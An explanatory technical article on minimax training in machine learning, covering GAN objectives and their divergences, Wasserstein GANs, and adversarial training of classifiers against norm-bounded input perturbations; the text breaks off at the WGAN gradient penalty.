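# Minimax training in machine learning: generative adversarial networks and adversarial training against worst-case inputs

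## What does it mean to train with a minimizing and a maximizing player?

Minimax training is a family of machine-learning methods that adjust one set of variables to lower a quantity and another set to raise the same quantity. Most of the research concerns two methods. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network, the generator, turns random noise into synthetic data such as images. Another network, the discriminator, scores how real an input looks, and training pushes the generator towards outputs that the discriminator cannot tell from real data. The second method, adversarial training, is a way to make a single network, usually a classifier, hard to fool. A search looks for small changes to the inputs that raise the classifier's error as much as possible within a fixed limit,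 and the classifier learns from the altered inputs.

The phrase "adversarial training" has two uses in the literature. Some papers apply it to GANs, whose two networks work against each other, and Goodfellow and colleagues used the term "adversarial process". The robustness literature, including *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), uses it to mean training on worst-case inputs. From here on, "adversarial training" refers only to training on worst-case inputs, and "GAN training" refers to the joint training of a generator and a discriminator.

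### From one player to two

Ordinary training has one player. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which papers usually write together as θ. For an input with a known correct answer, a loss function returns a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent uses it to move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this over batches of examples brings down the average loss.

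A minimax problem adds an opponent. Let f(x, y) be a function of two groups of variables, x from a set X and y from a set Y. The problem is

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{y \in Y} \; f(x, y).$$

The expression reads from the inside out. For each candidate x, the inner maximization finds the y that makes f largest, and φ(x) denotes that largest value. The outer minimization then chooses the x with the smallest φ(x), which is the x with the best worst case. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) call the two sides the min-player and the max-player in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*. Since f is the min-player's loss and the max-player's gain, their payoffs add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. Each "player" is a group of variables together with a rule for updating them.

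Swapping the two operators gives the maximin problem, max over y of min over x, in which y comes first and x replies. The maximin value can never exceed the minimax value. For any particular pair x′ and y′,

$$\min_{x} f(x, y') \;\le\; f(x', y') \;\le\; \max_{y} f(x', y).$$

The left side does not depend on x′ and the right side does not depend on y′, so the largest possible left side is no greater than the smallest possible right side. This means that replying to the other player's choice can help a player and never hurts.

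Sometimes the advantage is worth nothing. A saddle point is a pair (x\*, y\*) at which neither player can improve its own outcome by changing its choice alone:

$$f(x^*, y) \;\le\; f(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for every } x \in X,\ y \in Y.$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The function x² − y² has one at (0, 0), because changing x while y stays at 0 raises the value, and changing y while x stays at 0 lowers it. When a saddle point exists, the minimax and maximin values are equal, so the value does not depend on which player goes first.

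### When the order of play matters

The function f(x, y) = (x − y)², with x and y both between −1 and 1, is small when the two numbers are close and large when they are far apart.

Suppose the minimizing player chooses x first. If x = 0.5, the maximizing player's best reply is y = −1, which gives 2.25. In general, the best reply is whichever endpoint is farther from x, so φ(x) = (1 + |x|)². The minimum of φ is at x = 0, so the minimax value is φ(0) = 1.

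Now let y come first. Whatever y is, the reply x = y brings f down to 0. The maximin value is 0.

The gap rules out a saddle point, and it is easy to watch one fail to appear. Start at x = 0, y = 1. Changing y alone cannot raise f above 1, but changing x to 1 lowers it to 0. From there a jump to y = −1 raises f to 4, a move to x = −1 brings it back to 0, and the chase goes on for ever. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the same function on the interval from 0 to 1 as a trivial example of a minimax problem with no solution in the saddle-point sense. (Halving the interval cuts the minimax value to 1/4 and leaves the maximin value at 0.)

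The example still has solutions of a weaker kind. Jin and colleagues define a global minimax point as a pair in which y is a best reply to x, and x minimizes φ. The pairs (0, 1) and (0, −1) both qualify. Such a point exists whenever f is continuous and both sets are closed and bounded, whatever the shape of f. Economists call it a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution of a game in which a leader commits and a follower responds. Conventions differ on which player leads. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the maximizer first, so its formulas look like mirror images of the ones above.

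### What convexity would guarantee

In 1928, John von Neumann proved the first theorem on when the two orders of play give the same value, for games with finitely many moves and randomized play. The version that matters for optimization requires f to be convex in x for every fixed y, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. It also requires f to be concave in y for every fixed x, which means that such a line never runs above the graph. If f is also continuous, and X and Y are closed, bounded and convex, a saddle point exists and the order of play does not affect the value. The function (x − y)² is convex in x but not concave in y. It curves upwards in y, so its maxima over y are at the ends of the interval.

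Convex-concave problems are also tractable. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) counts how often an algorithm has to evaluate f and its gradient. In the convex-concave case, this count grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the number of digits of precision.

Neural networks have neither property. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its task is to return 1 for an input of 1, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. The straight line between the two zero-loss points therefore runs below the graph, so the loss is not convex. Layers interact in the same way throughout any real network. Daskalakis and colleagues list both GANs and robust training as applications whose objectives commonly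 lack convex-concave structure, and Mądry and colleagues describe their training problem as a non-convex minimization wrapped around a non-concave maximization.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, for general smooth functions, any algorithm can need exponentially many evaluations to find a point where neither player has a first-order improvement larger than a small tolerance. The bound applies to the worst function in a very broad class, which their proof builds out of logic gates, so a given GAN or classifier may not be this hard to train. But no efficient method is guaranteed to work across the whole class, so methods that work in practice do so because of some structure that the theorem does not assume.

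### Gradient descent-ascent

The usual procedure carries gradient descent over to two players. Gradient descent-ascent steps down the gradient of f in x and up the gradient of f in y:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \, \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \beta \, \nabla_y f(x_t, y_t).$$

Here t counts the steps, and α and β are the step sizes. If a step leaves X or Y, the procedure moves the point back to the nearest point in that set. The formula treats the players alike apart from the sign, so it doesn't specify which player leads. Many implementations partly restore that order by taking several ascent steps in y for each descent step in x, which brings y closer to a best reply before x moves again. The procedure may not converge, even on simple functions.

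### The two settings side by side

In both methods, one player moves first and the other responds. Jin and colleagues describe adversarial training as choosing a classifier and then choosing noise to undermine it, and a GAN as choosing a generator and then choosing a discriminator to expose it. The generator moves first in this game even though its update comes second in training. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) describes GAN training as optimizing the discriminator with the generator held fixed, then updating the generator. The generator's current weights are its move, the discriminator is optimized in response, and the update improves those weights in light of that response.

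| | GAN training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing player | Weights of the generator | Weights of the model |
| Maximizing player | Weights of the discriminator | A change to one input |
| Lifetime of the maximizer | The whole training run | Usually one training step |
| Main limit on the maximizer | What the discriminator network can represent and learn | An explicit cap on the size of the change |
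| Usual product | The generator | The model |

The largest practical difference is how long the maximizer lasts. A GAN trains one discriminator on the whole data set and keeps its parameters from step to step. Goodfellow and colleagues rely on this to alternate k discriminator steps with one generator step, because fully optimizing the discriminator after every change to the generator would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. They argue that the discriminator stays near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly, and they used k = 1 in their experiments, the setting that needs the least computation. After training, drawing a sample requires only a pass through the generator.

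In adversarial training, the maximum is inside the average over examples, so each training image has its own worst-case change. The attack normally computes this change afresh each time and then discards it, because a change that fooled the model with earlier weights may not fool it after the weights are updated. The maximizer's variables are pixel values, so there is no second network to maintain, but every training step involves a new optimization problem for each example.

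Reversing the order of minimization and maximization would undermine both methods. If the discriminator were fixed first, a generator could do well by producing only the output that the discriminator scores as most real. If the altered inputs were fixed before training, a classifier could learn those particular alterations and remain vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues trace their formulation, which judges a choice by its worst possible outcome, to Abraham Wald, a statistician who in the 1940s studied decision rules that minimize the maximum risk.

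### What the attacker may do

The maximizer in adversarial training represents an attacker that the finished model may face, whereas a discriminator exists only during training. Someone must therefore specify what that attacker can do in a threat model, without which a robustness figure has no definite meaning. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The official taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the same headings and also covers the stages of a system's life. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

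An attacker's knowledge of the network ranges from white-box to black-box access. In the definitions of *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020), a black-box attacker sees only the network's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker also sees the weights, the internal activations and the gradients. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes knowledge of the defences in white-box access, and adds gray-box attackers in between and a no-box attacker with no direct access. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) acknowledges that real attackers are mostly closer to the black-box case, but researchers usually test defences against white-box attacks because these are stronger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the network that Mądry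 and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against attackers without direct access to it.

For capabilities, most research limits the size of the change. Write δ for the list of changes to an input, one entry for each number in it. Two ways of measuring δ, called norms, dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

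The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The perturbation budget ε is the largest value of the chosen norm that the threat model allows.

A common budget for small images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. The attacker may therefore shift every colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but cannot fall below 0, because the result must be a valid image.

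How much change a budget ε allows depends on the norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting every value by 8 levels, the most an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255 is far tighter, allowing a shift of 8 levels in a single value or about a seventh of a level in every value. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 127 levels in a single value, which is more than the ℓ∞ budget allows, but only about 2 levels if the change is spread evenly.

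Researchers chose these norms partly to approximate which changes are too small for a person to notice, but they do this poorly. *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) points out that shifting or rotating a picture can produce a change with a very large norm, even though a person still sees the same picture. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* calls the norm-bounded threat model a crude approximation of similarity between images, but defends it as a step towards more realistic models.

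## What does the original GAN objective ask the generator to minimize?

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that when the generator trains against a discriminator that is always optimal, its task is to minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, here those of the real and generated images. Training needs to compare distributions, rather than pairs of images as a norm such as ℓ∞ does, because the generator's outputs should include each kind of picture about as often as the data does.

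### The value function

Let p_data be the probability distribution of real examples. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z from a fixed noise distribution p_z and turns it into an output G(z). These outputs have a distribution of their own, p_g. Sampling from p_g is easy, but there is usually no practical way to compute p_g(x), the probability density that the generator gives to a particular image x. The discriminator D maps an input x to a number between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that x is real when half of all inputs are. The two networks play a minimax game over the value function

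$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the distribution in its subscript, and log is the natural logarithm.

The first term averages log D(x) over real examples. It is never above 0, and it approaches 0 as the discriminator's output on real examples approaches 1. The second term averages log(1 − D(x)) over generated examples, and it approaches 0 as the discriminator's output on them approaches 0. The discriminator is trained to raise V, the sum of the two terms. With the sign reversed, V is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary two-class classifier, so training the discriminator is standard supervised learning. The generator affects only the second term, and it lowers V by producing outputs that the discriminator scores as real. If the discriminator returns ½ for every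 input, V is log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.386.

The algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Take m noise vectors and m real examples, estimate V on them, and move the discriminator's weights a step up the gradient. Do this k times, with fresh samples each time.
2. Take m new noise vectors and move the generator's weights one step down the gradient of the average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

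The second step uses no real examples. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, calculates how the discriminator's output depends on each pixel of the generated image, and then how each pixel depends on the generator's weights. Everything the generator learns about the data therefore comes through the discriminator. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, a written version of a conference lecture, Goodfellow (2017) argues that this makes GANs resistant to overfitting, since the generator cannot in practice copy training examples directly. By then he preferred to update both networks simultaneously, one step each.

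### The best possible discriminator

To find out what the generator minimizes, hold it fixed and ask which D makes V largest. Both averages can run over x, which puts V into a single integral:

$$V(D,G) = \int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x)) \,\big]\, dx.$$

If D can be any function at all, its value at one x places no constraint on its value at another, so the maximization splits into a separate problem at each point. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The quantity to maximize is a log y + b log(1 − y). Its derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b), and because the expression is concave in y, this point is the maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

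$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

The optimal discriminator assigns a score of 0.8 to an image that is four times as probable under p_data as under p_g, and 0.5 to one that is equally probable under both, however realistic it looks.

Rearranging the formula gives D\*/(1 − D\*) = p_data/p_g, so an optimal discriminator gives the ratio of the two densities even though neither can be computed directly. A GAN learns this ratio by training a classifier, which Goodfellow considers the main technical difference between GANs and older generative models such as Boltzmann machines. GANs are therefore also subject to the problems of classifiers, such as overfitting.

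### From the value function to the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The usual way to compare two distributions p and q is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx.$$

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and it generally changes when p and q are swapped. Maximum likelihood, the traditional method for fitting generative models, minimizes KL(p_data‖p_g). Arjovsky and Bottou point out in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that this divergence is extremely high when a model gives almost no probability to some of the real data, but very low when a model generates fake-looking samples.

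The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) treats the two distributions alike. It compares each with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The JSD ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to log 2 (about 0.693), when they do not overlap. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether a sample comes from p or from q. The JSD is the average amount of information, in nats, that the sample gives about the result of the flip. A value of log 2 means that one sample is always enough to determine the result.

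Now put D\* into the value function and call the result C(G):

$$C(G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\log \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}\right].$$

Both denominators equal 2m(x), where m is the average of p_data and p_g. Taking the factor of 2 out of each logarithm leaves two KL divergences to m and subtracts log 2 twice:

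$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g).$$

Since the JSD is never negative, C(G) cannot fall below −log 4, and it reaches that value only when p_g = p_data. The optimal discriminator then returns ½ everywhere.

### A worked example with two outcomes

Suppose the data consist of two kinds of item, A and B, in equal numbers, and the generator produces A 90% of the time.

| | A | B |
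|---|---|---|
| p_data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p_g | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D\* = p_data/(p_data + p_g) | 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.357 | 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833 |

The generator makes too many As, so an A is more likely to be fake than real. The value at the optimal discriminator is

$$0.5\log 0.357 + 0.5\log 0.833 + 0.9\log 0.643 + 0.1\log 0.167 \approx -1.183.$$

Adding log 4 to this value gives 0.203, and half of that is the JSD, about 0.102 nats. Calculating the JSD directly from its definition gives the same result. The average of the two distributions is (0.7, 0.3), their KL divergences to that average are about 0.087 and 0.116, and the mean of those divergences is 0.102.

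The example also shows why the size of the generator's step matters. With the discriminator fixed at these scores, the generator minimizes V by producing only B, which lowers V to about −2.40. This is far below −1.386, the lowest value possible against an optimal discriminator, so V no longer measures a divergence. Once the discriminator adapts to the new generator, the JSD is 0.216, more than double its previous value. A smaller step, from 90% A to 80%, would have reduced the JSD to 0.051.

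*GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) points out that updating the generator leaves the discriminator no longer optimal, so training alternates between an approximate divergence and something that is not a divergence. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) describes the same mismatch by looking at the discriminator's scores. The generator's update raises only the scores on generated examples, and the scores on real examples don't change until the discriminator's next update. If training lowered the JSD directly, the scores on real examples would fall towards ½ as the scores on generated examples rose.

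### The 2014 convergence theorem

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that p_g converges to p_data in an idealized version of their algorithm. The result holds if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum for the current generator at every step, and each update changes p_g so as to improve C.

In the proof, the variable is p_g. For any fixed D, V is linear in p_g, because doubling the probability of an image doubles its contribution to the second term. The maximum of a collection of linear functions is convex, so C is convex in p_g. Its only minimum is at p_data, and according to the proof, sufficiently small downhill updates to p_g will reach it. Over the space of all distributions and all discriminators, V is also concave in D, so the GAN is a convex-concave game. Its saddle point is p_g = p_data with D = ½ everywhere, where V is −log 4. From there, changing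 p_g alone leaves V unchanged, and changing D alone cannot increase it.

Real training breaks all of these conditions. Finite networks can represent only some distributions, and p_data may not be among them. The discriminator usually gets only one or a few steps for each generator step, so it is never quite optimal. Gradient descent also updates the generator's weights rather than p_g directly, which removes the convexity that the proof relies on. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that representing the discriminator as a neural network generally destroys concavity too. In the conference version of the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that generators represent a limited family of distributions, ["so the proofs do not apply"], but defended neural networks because they performed well in practice.

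Giving the discriminator more steps to restore the second condition can make training worse. Arjovsky and Bottou report that generator updates get consistently worse as the discriminator gets better. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues tested the effect of extra steps in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), using synthetic data and the modified generator loss that most implementations use. Training with 100 discriminator steps per generator step did worse than training with 1, 5 or 10. Part of the problem is that the theorem uses the true p_data, while a real discriminator sees a finite training set. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) argues that finite samples inevitably lead to a discriminator that separates real from generated samples perfectly and is flat around them, which gives the generator no gradient to follow.

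The idealized 2014 analysis also left open whether and how an initial guess can evolve gradually into p_data, according to *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (Huang and Zhang, 2022). The paper constructs such a path, along which every generated point moves continuously down the slope of log(1 − D\*) while D\* adjusts to the changing distribution. The JSD never rises along this path, and p_g converges to p_data.

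Their proof still assumes that points can move freely, but a generator network cannot move its outputs that way. Huang and Zhang show that the standard algorithm in effect shifts a batch of generated points in the right direction and then fits the generator to the shifted points by mean squared error. This fit requires each output to land on its own target, although the batch only needs to match the targets as a group. They argue that this stricter requirement alone can make training diverge.

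### Why the generator's gradient vanishes

The minimax loss gives the generator little gradient at the start of training. Generated images look nothing like real ones at that stage, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence and D(G(z)) is close to 0, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat.

The effect is easiest to see in the discriminator's last layer. That layer computes a real number a, called the logit, and converts it into a probability by D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D. At D = 0.01 its magnitude is 0.01, so the generator gets the weakest training signal from the samples that the discriminator most confidently classifies as fake.

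As a remedy, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in the 2014 paper that the generator replace log(1 − D(G(z))) with the loss −log D(G(z)), which later work calls the non-saturating loss. Its derivative with respect to a is −(1 − D), which has magnitude 0.99 at D = 0.01.

| D(G(z)) | Gradient magnitude, minimax loss | Gradient magnitude, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
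| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Both derivatives are negative, so both losses push the logit up for any single output. But in a batch of generated images, the minimax loss puts most weight on those the discriminator already classifies as real, while the non-saturating loss puts most weight on those it classifies as fake.

Goodfellow explains the difference between the minimax and non-saturating losses by comparison with ordinary classification. A classifier minimizes cross-entropy, and its gradient vanishes only when the classifier is already right, which is harmless. In the minimax game, the generator maximizes the discriminator's cross-entropy, so the generator's gradient vanishes when the discriminator correctly rejects generated samples. The non-saturating loss keeps the cross-entropy but swaps the labels, so the generator minimizes the discriminator's cross-entropy on generated samples labeled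 as real.

The full gradient multiplies these factors by how the logit changes with the image and how the image changes with the generator's weights. Suppose real data follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and generated data follow one with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. The optimal logit is log(p_data/p_g) = 10x − 50, which has a slope of 10 everywhere. At x = 0, D\* is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the minimax loss passes on almost none of this slope, while the non-saturating loss passes on nearly all of it. Fedus and colleagues make the same argument with two widely separated bell curves, where the discriminator's output is almost flat but the non-saturating loss amplifies the small differences that remain. The non-saturating loss helps only if the logit has a useful slope, and an optimal discriminator need not provide one when the two distributions do not overlap.

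### What the non-saturating loss minimizes

With the non-saturating loss, the generator's loss is no longer the negative of the discriminator's, so the game is not zero-sum and no single value function describes it. The result C(G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD therefore applies to the minimax loss, which most GANs do not use for the generator. According to Fedus and colleagues, the experiments published in 2014 already used the non-saturating loss, and many later criticisms of the "standard GAN" apply only to the minimax version.

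Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the non-saturating loss has the same fixed point as the original minimax loss but gives stronger gradients early in training. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the fixed points match if the generator can represent any distribution, since every divergence is then smallest at p_g = p_data. If the generator can represent only some distributions, the fixed points generally differ, because the two losses lead to different compromises.

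They also identify what the new loss minimizes. Suppose the discriminator is optimal and the generator shifts a little probability towards some image x. The change in 2·JSD per unit of added probability is log(1 − D\*(x)) plus a constant. The constant has no effect, because whatever probability the generator adds in one place it must remove elsewhere. Following the minimax loss is therefore the same as descending the JSD. The corresponding quantity for the non-saturating loss is −log D\*(x), and the divergence that changes at this rate is

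$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tfrac12 p_{\text{data}} + \tfrac12 p_g \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{data}}\right).$$

Shannon and colleagues call the KL term the softened reverse KL. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) likewise states that, with an optimal discriminator, the minimax update follows the gradient of a scaled JSD but the non-saturating update does not.

Unlike the JSD, this divergence penalizes a generator with the non-saturating loss much less for leaving something out than for producing something that the data do not contain. If the data are half A and half B and the generator produces only A, the softened reverse KL is 0.131. If the data are all A and the generator produces half A and half B, the softened reverse KL is infinite. The JSD is 0.216 in both cases.

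To check the theory, Shannon and colleagues trained a GAN whose generator had two parameters, the mean and width of a single bell curve. The data came from an equal mixture of two bell curves, with means 0 and 2 and standard deviations 0.3 and 1, so the generator could not fit it exactly. After 4,000 generator updates, each preceded by five discriminator updates, the minimax loss had led approximately to the minimum of the JSD, and the non-saturating loss approximately to the minimum of the softened reverse KL. Results with a learned discriminator agreed with those using the exact optimal discriminator. This generator is far simpler than an image model, but the experiment shows that the two losses can lead to different solutions.

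In the form that Shannon and colleagues give, the objective is a divergence that is zero only when the distributions match. This resolves an earlier worry of Arjovsky and Bottou, who had written the objective in the equivalent form KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2·JSD and suspected a fault in it because the minus sign seemed to push the distributions apart.

It is still debatable whether any divergence describes real GAN training. Fedus and colleagues view training as a way to reach an equilibrium, and it need not lower a particular divergence at each step. The softened reverse KL explains some of their evidence, in which the non-saturating loss has a strong gradient on separated bell curves and the JSD does not. But it does not explain another of their experiments, in which a generator confined to a line learned to match data on a parallel line. The softened reverse KL is infinite until the lines coincide,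 so it provides no gradient, and the generator must have been following the slope of an imperfect discriminator.

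## What changes when the GAN loss is replaced?

Many replacements for the GAN loss respond to a problem that Arjovsky and Bottou described. Real and generated images may barely overlap, and a discriminator that separates them perfectly gives the generator no useful gradient. A 64 × 64 colour image is a point in a 12,288-dimensional space. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can reach at most a 100-dimensional part of that space, and real images probably also occupy a low-dimensional part. Two such sets rarely overlap much. For example, two curves in a plane usually cross only at isolated points, if at all, and a single point on a curve has zero probability.

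Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, under these conditions, an optimal discriminator exists that classifies essentially all the data correctly and is flat around almost every real and generated point. The JSD is then log 2, however close together the two sets lie. To test this, they trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the frozen generator already made good images. The gradient of the minimax loss shrank quickly, by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 updates in what they call the best case. The gradient of the non-saturating loss usually grew but became noisier, and following it made the images worse.

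"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" suggests adding random noise to real and generated images, which spreads both distributions out until they overlap. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the noisy distributions shrinks as the original distributions approach each other, but it also depends on the amount of noise. The paper therefore turns to the Wasserstein distance, which directly accounts for how far apart the distributions are.

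### Two point masses

Suppose all real data sit at 0 on the number line and the generator always outputs θ. If θ = 0, the JSD is 0. For any other θ, the two distributions do not overlap, so the JSD is constant at log 2 and gradient descent has no direction to follow.

The Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the lowest average distance over which probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

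$$W_1(p,q) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Each γ is a transport plan, which specifies how much probability moves from each x to each y. With two point masses, the only plan moves everything from 0 to θ, so W₁ = |θ|. The slope of W₁ is 1 or −1, and a downhill step always moves θ towards the data.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same calculation for two parallel lines. It also proves that W₁, unlike the JSD, is guaranteed to change continuously with the weights of an ordinary feedforward generator and to have a gradient almost everywhere.

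### f-GAN: many divergences, one bound

An earlier generalization kept the idea of a divergence but allowed a choice of which one. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, start from the family of f-divergences,

$$D_f(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g) = \int p_g(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right) dx,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = (u − 1)² gives a Pearson χ² divergence.

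The formula contains two densities that nobody can compute, but a lower bound removes them. A convex function lies on or above all its tangent lines. For a line of slope t, the highest position that stays below f is tu − f\*(t), where f\*(t) = sup over u of (ut − f(u)) is the convex conjugate of f. Now choose a slope T(x) for every x, put the density ratio in place of u, and multiply by p_g(x). In the first term p_g cancels, which leaves

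$$D_f(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f^*(T(x))].$$

Both terms are averages over samples, so T can be a neural network. Training T to maximize the bound tightens it, while the generator is trained to minimize it. The bound is exact when T(x) = f′(p_data(x)/p_g(x)), provided the network can represent that function.

For the KL divergence, f\*(t) = e^(t−1). In the earlier example, the data are half A and half B, and the generator produces A 90% of the time. Setting T = 1 everywhere gives a bound of 0, while the best T, about 0.41 on A and 2.61 on B, gives the true divergence of 0.511. Setting T = log D and f\*(t) = −log(1 − eᵗ) reproduces the original GAN's value function exactly.

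Nowozin and colleagues tested how the choice of divergence affects the result by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. The learned mean was 0.62 with the Pearson divergence, 1.03 with KL and 1.56 with reverse KL, and each fitted model scored best on the divergence it was trained with. As with the minimax and non-saturating losses, the choice matters when the generator cannot match the data. Choosing a different f-divergence does not solve the non-overlap problem, because every f-divergence depends only on density ratios. With two point masses, these ratios are 0 or infinite whether θ is 0.001 or 1,000.

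### The Wasserstein GAN

Searching over all transport plans between two image distributions is intractable. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality replaces the search over plans with a search over functions:

$$W_1(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \sup_{\|D\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[D(x)].$$

The condition under the supremum requires D to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that |D(x) − D(y)| is at most ‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so D has a slope of at most 1 in every direction. In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), D is a network called the critic, which outputs a score that can be any real number.

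One half of the duality takes a single line. For any transport plan γ and any 1-Lipschitz D,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[D(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[D(x)-D(y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\|x-y\|.$$

For any critic that satisfies the slope limit, the objective therefore cannot exceed the minimum transport cost, W₁. By the theorem, the best such critic reaches this value. Without the limit, multiplying all the critic's scores by ten would raise the objective tenfold, so there would be no maximum. If the slope limit is K instead of 1, the maximum is K times W₁.

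Limiting the critic's scores would make the maximum finite, but it would not measure how far apart the distributions are. If D has to stay between −1 and 1, it can still score the real point mass 1 and the generated one −1, so the difference is 2 even when the two are very close. If D's slope is limited to 1 instead, the difference cannot exceed |θ|, the distance between them. For θ > 0, the best critic is D(x) = −x, so the generator's gradient has the same size wherever it starts.

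The generator minimizes −𝔼[D(G(z))]. Arjovsky and colleagues took five critic steps per generator step. They argued that more critic training should help, unlike in a standard GAN, because it brings the gradient closer to that of W₁.

### Three ways to limit the slope

Arjovsky and colleagues used **weight clipping**. After every critic update, they forced each weight w back into a fixed interval:

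$$w \leftarrow \max(-c, \min(c, w)), \qquad c = 0.01.$$

Clipping the critic's weights to [−c, c] limits its slope to some K that depends on c and the architecture, but the value of K is unknown. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) calls clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. A large c makes the critic slow to train, and a small c can make gradients vanish in a deep network. In a chain of ten linear layers with one unit each, weights of 0.01 give a slope of 10⁻²⁰. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) notes that clipping also allows only a subset of the K-Lipschitz functions, which rules out many permissible critics.

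That paper introduced the **gradient penalty** of WGAN-GP, which adds a term to the loss that the critic minimizes:

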